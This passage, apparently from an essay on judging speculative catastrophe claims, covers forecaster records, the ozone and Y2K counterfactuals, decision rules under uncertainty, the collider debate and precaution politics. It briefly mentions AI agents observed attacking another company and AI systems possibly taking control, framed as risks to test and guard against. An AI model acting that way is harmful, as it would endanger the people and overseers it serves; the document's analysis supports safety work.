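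The experts did better on that question. If we had trusted the two groups equally beforehand, this result alone should raise our confidence in the experts' view of AI progress from 50 to about 79 per cent. It bears mostly on the antecedent of A, because it suggests that very capable systems may arrive sooner than superforecasters thought. It is little evidence about whether such systems would take control, since someone who correctly predicts how quickly machines learn mathematics can still be wrong about what they will do with it.

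A good short-term record helps to identify people who reason carefully and follow the news. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ordinary scores are a good way to judge forecasts of very rare events, and that doubt applies here too. Extinction by 2100 also depends on things that barely affect a three-year forecast, such as which weapons exist in 2070. The tie between the groups gives us no good reason to choose 1 per cent over 6, and a poor score on AI is a reason to be less sure of both estimates. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but notes that under some assumptions, whether faster science is worth its dangers depends on which group we believe.

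### When the catastrophe doesn't come

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, people have to decide whether the warning led people to avert it or it was never going to happen. The damage to the ozone layer and the year-2000 computer problem show how much the evidence for deciding between these explanations can vary.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987 and later banned almost all production.

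In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated the "world avoided", in which ozone-destroying chemicals were never restricted and their production grew by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light in the northern middle latitudes had more than doubled in summer. This would have been a disaster for health and farming, but the simulation does not show that it would have been an existential catastrophe.

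Nobody can observe that world, but the evidence for it is strong. Chemists had measured the relevant reactions in laboratories. In 1987, scientists flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone was low where a reactive form of chlorine was high. The damage had therefore begun, and the simulation only had to extend a process that scientists had already observed. The prevention conditional also has evidence behind it, because chlorine in the stratosphere slowly declined after production fell, and the ozone layer began to recover.

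Nobody had predicted the ozone hole over Antarctica. It formed because of reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which the early models left out, and this omission made the forecasts too reassuring. The weakest part of the simulation is probably the assumption of 3 per cent growth, since people might have bought fewer spray cans even without a treaty. But slower growth would mostly have delayed the damage, because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

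The year-2000 problem is much harder to judge. To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Some people feared failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and when 2000 arrived, very little went wrong.

Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. The quiet New Year is consistent with both explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them. Countries that made less effort are a better test. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent relatively little, and they also had few serious problems. Suppose we had considered the two explanations equally likely, and thought these countries had a 30 per cent chance of escaping so easily if the danger was real and a 95 per cent chance if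 it was exaggerated. Our confidence that the danger was real should then fall from 50 to 24 per cent.

Defenders of the repairs reasonably answer that those countries depended less on old computer systems and could use software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. If this raises the 30 per cent to 70, our confidence falls only to 42 per cent. Some of the faults were certainly real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of more than 150 pregnant women wrong, and so miscalculated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But faults like this don't show that power grids would have collapsed.

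People also disagree about what "without the repairs" means. The harm would surely have been great if nobody had ever corrected the programs, but it might have been modest, and the cost much lower, if engineers had waited and repaired whatever broke. Waiting would clearly have been worse for ozone, because the gases already in the air would have kept doing damage for decades.

If AI companies spend heavily on safety and no catastrophe follows, people will argue about whether the spending prevented one or was unnecessary. The companies can collect some of the evidence now by running the same agents in a closed environment with and without each safeguard, and publishing beforehand what they expect to happen without it. This would show fairly directly what each safeguard prevents in those tests, but it would be much weaker evidence about systems more capable than those tested.

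## Deciding what weight the claim should have in action

People usually have to act before anyone has finished testing a claim. Whether a claim is a prediction is a separate question from whether it gives somebody a reason to act. That the brightening sun will make the Earth uninhabitable is a good prediction, but nobody needs to act on it this century. A homeowner who thinks a fire is unlikely still buys fire insurance, because the loss would ruin her and the policy is cheap.

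How much a claim should influence action depends on the evidence for it, but also on how bad the outcome would be, what people could do about it, and what they would have to give up to do it. The decision is hardest when people know how bad the outcome would be but not how likely it is.

### Four rules for one decision

Suppose all we know about a new technology is that its chance of killing everyone is somewhere between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100. With 8 billion people alive, that is between 8,000 and 80 million expected deaths. (An expected number is an average weighted by probability. The actual number would be either zero or 8 billion.)

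We need a few more invented figures to compare policies. The technology would also save a million lives through better medicines. A ban would remove the danger, but none of those lives would be saved. Safeguards would remove nine tenths of the danger, but 50,000 people would die because of the delay. The table counts each life not saved as a death.

| Policy | Expected deaths if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 | Expected deaths if the chance is 1 in 100 |
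|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 8,000 | 80,000,000 |
| Add safeguards | 50,800 | 8,050,000 |
| Ban | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four common rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | Choice | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value: minimise expected deaths | Any of the three, depending on the probability | A single probability, and a value for each outcome |
| Worst case: choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad | Ban | Which outcomes are possible |
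| Precaution: prevent a possible catastrophe without waiting for proof | Safeguards or a ban | How bad and how well supported a danger must be, and which remedy to use |
| Robust satisficing: choose what does acceptably across the whole range | Safeguards, on one standard | The range, and what counts as acceptable |

Someone who minimises expected deaths would carry on if the chance of catastrophe were below about 1 in 144,000, add safeguards if it were between that and about 1 in 840, and ban the technology if it were higher. But she has only a range, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100. If she treats every probability in it as equally likely, the average is about 1 in 200, and she should choose the ban. If she treats each tenfold interval as equally likely, so that the chance is as likely to lie between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the average is about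 1 in 920, and safeguards are narrowly the better choice. The evidence doesn't favour either way of averaging.

The worst-case rule avoids this problem because it ignores probabilities. Everyone could die if people carry on, even with safeguards, so the rule favours the ban, and would do so just as strongly if the chance were one in a trillion.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to bad outcomes. One is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. The other is risk avoidance, giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. If scientists discovered that the chance of a catastrophe was exactly 1 in 10,000, only risk avoidance would still apply. The paper prefers risk avoidance, but shows that either reason can support a milder rule that gives worst cases extra weight without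 ignoring everything else.

One such rule, the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If we apply it to the two columns of figures and give the lower one 90 per cent of the weight, safeguards average about 851,000 deaths, which is better than the ban. At 80 per cent, the ban is better. The user has to choose the weight, and people who disagree about the policy will probably disagree about the weight too.

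Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, describes the precautionary principle roughly as the rule that people should take measures against an activity that can lead to a catastrophe for health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as a reason for such a rule. Regulators often disregarded possible harm when nobody had proved the causal link, and by the time scientists had linked asbestos to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

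The principle's phrase "take measures" doesn't specify which ones. One way to make the principle more exact is to minimise the probability of harm, but the philosopher Martin Peterson showed in 2006 that this goes wrong when some harms are worse than others. For example, it would favour a 0.9 per cent chance of human extinction over a 1 per cent chance of a factory fire.

To apply robust satisficing, suppose a policy is acceptable if it doesn't lead to more than ten times as many expected deaths as the best policy anywhere in the range. Safeguards pass, since they are at most about eight times as bad. A ban and carrying on both fail, because a ban is 125 times as bad as carrying on at the low end of the range, and carrying on is 80 times as bad as a ban at the high end. If the limit were five times instead of ten, no policy would pass. The rule suits this example well because it doesn't require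 a probability that nobody has, but people still have to choose the limit, and the evidence can't settle that choice.

### Kent's argument about the collider

Kent applied expected value to claim C. Dar's group had put the chance that the Brookhaven collider would destroy the Earth during its ten-year run below 1 in 50 million. About six billion people were alive at the time, so a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths, even though few people would worry about a 1 in 50 million chance of dying. Kent compared that chance to an American's annual chance of being killed by a shark. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, would mean 60,000 expected deaths.

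Kent asks whether the government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill exactly 120 people, which it surely would not have. He argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the same expected number of people, because people are normally averse to risk. So nobody should call the limit on the risk "safe" by itself. But Alvaro de Rújula, who led the safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, thought it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

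Kent also compared the collider with British rules on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Allowing the same expected number of deaths limits the chance of killing everyone to about $10^{-15}$ per year. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years with ten billion people alive at a time, each living for a century, its destruction would mean the loss of $10^{17}$ lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit to about $10^{-22}$.

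One objection is that Kent leaves out the benefits of physics. He partly accepts this, but points out that the collider's benefits would not have persuaded anyone to accept 120 certain deaths. Another objection relies on the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent replies that the number of natural deaths would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

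Kent's case against the word "safe" is convincing, but no safety argument can show that a risk is below the stricter limits. In an example from Ord and colleagues, an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The total risk can then be below $10^{-15}$ only if the risk is below $10^{-12}$ even when the argument is flawed. That figure would have to come from our prior opinion of strangelets, because the safety argument can't support it. Kent's practical advice doesn't depend on these numbers. He recommends that people agree on an acceptable limit well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate.

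### An opposite danger for every precaution

Often nobody has even a limit like Kent's to multiply, and someone argues that the mere possibility of a catastrophe is reason enough to prevent it. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed that this argument is open to an old objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief worthwhile. The objection is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward.

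A precaution against one catastrophe might lead to another. Closing a collider because it might destroy the Earth could prevent a discovery that would one day save humanity from some other disaster. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to decide what to do, we would have to both close the collider and keep it open.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made this into a test. Before acting on a mere possibility, we should check whether the same action could just as plausibly have the opposite effect, or whether the alternative could just as plausibly have an equally bad effect. If either is true, the original possibility gives us no reason to choose either way.

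The test should not end the discussion, though. Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) calls such arguments "weak and preliminary", because each side mentions only some of the possible effects and a fuller analysis may make both arguments obsolete. The Cato Institute's *paralyzing principle* describes a case where the opposite danger is real. A country that avoids nuclear power for fear of accidents will probably burn more fossil fuels, and doctors have good evidence that coal smoke kills people. By contrast, somebody could invent a story in which large food reserves lead to human extinction, but it would have nothing like the support that soot measurements give to N.

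Philosophers who defend precaution usually require some minimum plausibility. Jeroen Hopster lists several versions of this requirement. Henry Shue calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement", while Stephen Gardiner asks for "realistic outcomes".

Gardiner's requirement is part of the "core precautionary principle" that he proposed in 2006. He adapted it from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had considered when it is reasonable to follow the worst-case rule. Gardiner's conditions are roughly these:

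1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious choice guarantees.
3. The other choices could have outcomes they can't accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The technology in our example meets the third condition, and arguably the first, but not the second, because a million lives are a great deal to give up. So the principle doesn't support the ban, though it might if the technology only made better perfume. The second condition is also where people disagree about banning advanced AI, since some expect it to cure cancer and others expect only slightly better advertising. The fourth condition excludes C, given the evidence against C.

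*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that Gardiner's principle fits our intuitions about caution less well than he claims. It instead offers a few practices from navigation and argues that they can't be ranked from weak to strong. This is plausible at sea, where posting a lookout, slowing down in fog and carrying lifeboats protect people in different ways. But a list of sensible practices doesn't give a government a way to settle a dispute over a ban.

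*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) raises a more general difficulty. It proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, although people make such trade-offs constantly. If a government had to reduce the chance of catastrophe before doing anything else, it could not build a school as long as another telescope might find one more asteroid. Gardiner's second condition avoids some of these absurd results, but only by leaving most real decisions to another rule.

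### Which possibilities to include

All four rules need a list of possible outcomes, and Hansson observed that where decision-makers draw the line between possible and impossible can affect a decision as much as which rule they choose. Betz thinks they should distinguish between his three kinds of possibility (shown, refuted and merely stated) and expect surprises, since the list may omit a serious possibility.

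A government can therefore apply the worst-case rule twice, first to the outcomes that somebody has shown to be possible and then to those that nobody has refuted. If both lead to the same policy, it doesn't need to settle which outcomes are possible. If the two policies differ, it knows which scenario is responsible and can pay someone to investigate it. To prepare for surprises, it can favour policies that are easy to correct and general protections such as food reserves, which help in a volcanic winter as well as a nuclear one.

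Betz also treats the rules as arguments to weigh against one another in a debate, along with moral arguments that are not about consequences. For example, nobody could consistently accept every demand made in the name of precaution, sustainability and a ban on risky technologies. Weighing the rules suits our example better than looking for the one correct rule. A million deaths from a ban and a possible 80 million from carrying on both matter to the decision, and anyone who follows a rule that ignores either should have to explain why.

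### The dispute over policy

Although both have worked at research centres on existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that considering a speculative claim can do harm, contrary to what we have assumed so far. They stress "response risk", the danger that comes from the response to a threat.

In an earlier version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2021) worried about where researchers direct their attention. They argued that researchers often rank AI above climate change because they can tell a more complete story about AI killing everyone, one that nobody can yet rule out. They wrote that a field searching for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". This complaint is weaker now that investigators have watched AI agents attack another company, but it still applies to the later steps of A, for which nobody has comparable evidence.

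The Cambridge researchers Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss a similar complaint in *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, that talk of general AI diverts people from the problems of the specialised systems already in use. They answer that studying different dangers needn't be zero-sum, and that work on present technology may help to prevent later disasters. That may be true over a decade, since a new subject can attract new money, but a committee that has to spend a fixed budget by March must choose which dangers to fund.

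The other worry is what Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments facing a threat use emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions underpin much of the surveillance that followed. The United States also used the threat of sudden nuclear war to justify letting the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers available to them, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster.

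Their main example from the study of existential risk is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". He considered what might be necessary if some future invention would by default destroy civilisation. His suggestions included constantly monitoring everyone through a wearable "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. The invention was hypothetical, but he published the paper in a policy journal with a list of policy implications. A ruler who wanted such a system anyway could easily treat the hypothetical danger as real, which is the mistake Nordmann complained about.

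Expected value can make extreme measures look reasonable. With Kent's $10^{17}$ future lives, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million is worth as much as saving a billion people. Cremer and Kemp compare this to "Pascal's mugging", a story in which a stranger offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promise is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

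They suggest ignoring any danger below some threshold of plausibility. This would exclude the mugger's threat, but a fixed probability would be a poor threshold. If governments ignored every risk below one in a million, they could ignore 10,000 separate risks of one in two million each, which together amount to about one in 200. It makes more sense to require some positive evidence, as Norton does for possibility, which would also exclude the mugger's threat because there is no evidence for it.

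Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, give a political reason for not basing policy on them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they can examine, and a number based on someone's private judgement isn't one. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks, and oppose restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate could justify.

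This is close to robust satisficing, but it is less neutral than it looks, because a policy that is worthwhile even at negligible risk may be far from enough if the risk is at the top of the range. In our example, someone who required the policy to be worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 would reject the safeguards, although they would save about 72 million lives in expectation if the risk were 1 in 100.

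The critics don't agree on what to do either. Cremer and Kemp think researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly. They cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon as evidence that governments can hold back a technology. They want ordinary citizens to deliberate on such measures and approve them, partly because they expect diverse groups to make fewer mistakes than a small circle of experts. Citizens should have a say in how much danger to accept in return for better medicines. But they are less able to judge technical questions, such as how high smoke rises, and the people who will be alive in 2300 can't take part.

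Defenders of early action reply that nobody can wait for a precedent when the first case would be the last. The LSE's *Risky Business* adds that the danger may be greater than people think as well as smaller, and that repeating a potentially ruinous action will certainly lead to ruin eventually. As with repeated runs of a collider, this holds only if each repetition carries its own chance of ruin. The defenders are right that nobody can wait for a precedent, and this answers anyone who demands a past extinction as proof. But it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who ask for a justification that the public can examine. Tests of individual steps could provide one before any catastrophe.

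### Who will do the speculative work?

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie argues that scientific institutions discourage the search for that evidence. He distinguishes "cold" searches, in which scientists methodically explore ideas close to those they already accept, from "hot" searches, in which they try distant ones. Studying existential risks requires hot searches because the risks are unprecedented, involve many interacting systems, and may come from sources nobody has thought of.

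But scientists depend on their colleagues' approval for grants and publications, and funders prefer projects with clear goals and likely results. Currie cites a report that only three or four in a hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, so a young scientist has good reason to choose safe projects. Even taking an unpopular idea seriously can damage a scientist's reputation. Currie, following the philosopher Huw Price, calls this a "reputation trap". The specialists who refused to let Manheim quote them seem to have feared such a trap.

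These pressures make it risky to treat a danger's absence from journals as evidence of safety. They don't show that any particular neglected danger is real, since they also keep out a good deal of nonsense. Money has become easier to find than Currie's argument suggests. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 one funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million in grants related to potential risks from AI. They worry that a few rich donors have too much influence over the field, which could replace one kind of conformity with another.

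Currie compares the study of existential risk to conservation biology, where researchers may have to recommend action before they are comfortable with the evidence. He also warns that policymakers may take early results too seriously and act rashly, or lose faith after several false alarms. Researchers can speculate more freely if everyone understands that a speculative result justifies only a modest response.

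### A graded rule

One way to build in that understanding is to let the strength of the evidence limit what a claim can justify:

| Support for the claim | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| A bare possibility that nobody has refuted | A little research, to look for a mechanism or a refutation |
| A mechanism with positive evidence for some of its steps | More research, monitoring, and measures that people can reverse at modest cost |
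| An estimate whose reasoning has passed tests it could have failed | Costly measures, including some that are hard to reverse |

The response to CFCs roughly followed this pattern. In 1978, after chemists had explained how CFCs could destroy ozone but before anyone had found the ozone hole, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. The ban cost little because other propellants were available. The much costlier worldwide phase-out came only after scientists had measured the damage.

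The table sets upper limits, and even a well-tested estimate may be too low to justify spending much. For example, the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth this century is low enough that monitoring is sufficient. Research comes first because it can greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose the chance of disaster in our example is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100. Without a study to show which figure is right, the best choice is a ban, which would lose a million lives. With a study completed before anyone had to decide, people could carry on in the first case and ban the technology in the second. The expected loss would fall to about 504,000 lives, so the study would save nearly half a million lives on average.

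Under this rule, C justified the physicists' investigations and perhaps a short delay while they finished, but now justifies little more. N justifies experiments with burning rubble and larger food reserves, which people can eat even if no war comes. A justifies closed tests, monitoring, limits on what AI agents can reach, and pauses when a test goes badly. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would need stronger evidence for the later steps.

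The most serious objection is that the evidence for a costly measure may arrive too late. If AI systems could take control soon after they became able to, the first evidence strong enough to justify a ban might be the takeover itself. The rule therefore needs an exception for cases where waiting would remove the chance to act. But people who predict catastrophe often say that time is running out, so anyone who claims the exception should say which step will remove that chance, roughly when they expect it, and what signs they expect beforehand. Even then, a bare possibility shouldn't qualify because, by Manson's reasoning, someone could propose an opposite possibility with the same deadline.

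It is also hard to know which measures are reversible. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency, and a company that pauses may lose its best engineers to a rival that doesn't. Research can be dangerous too, which is why there is a dispute over laboratory work on influenza viruses. According to Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, one study found it unclear whether research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, would raise or lower existential risk.

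Doing nothing can also be irreversible. A company that publishes an AI model's files can't recall the copies, but if it waits, it can still publish them next year. The graded rule would be badly biased if it required strong evidence to delay publication and none to go ahead. People should therefore consider whether the activity can be reversed, as well as whether the precaution can, which in this case favours delaying publication until the tests are finished.
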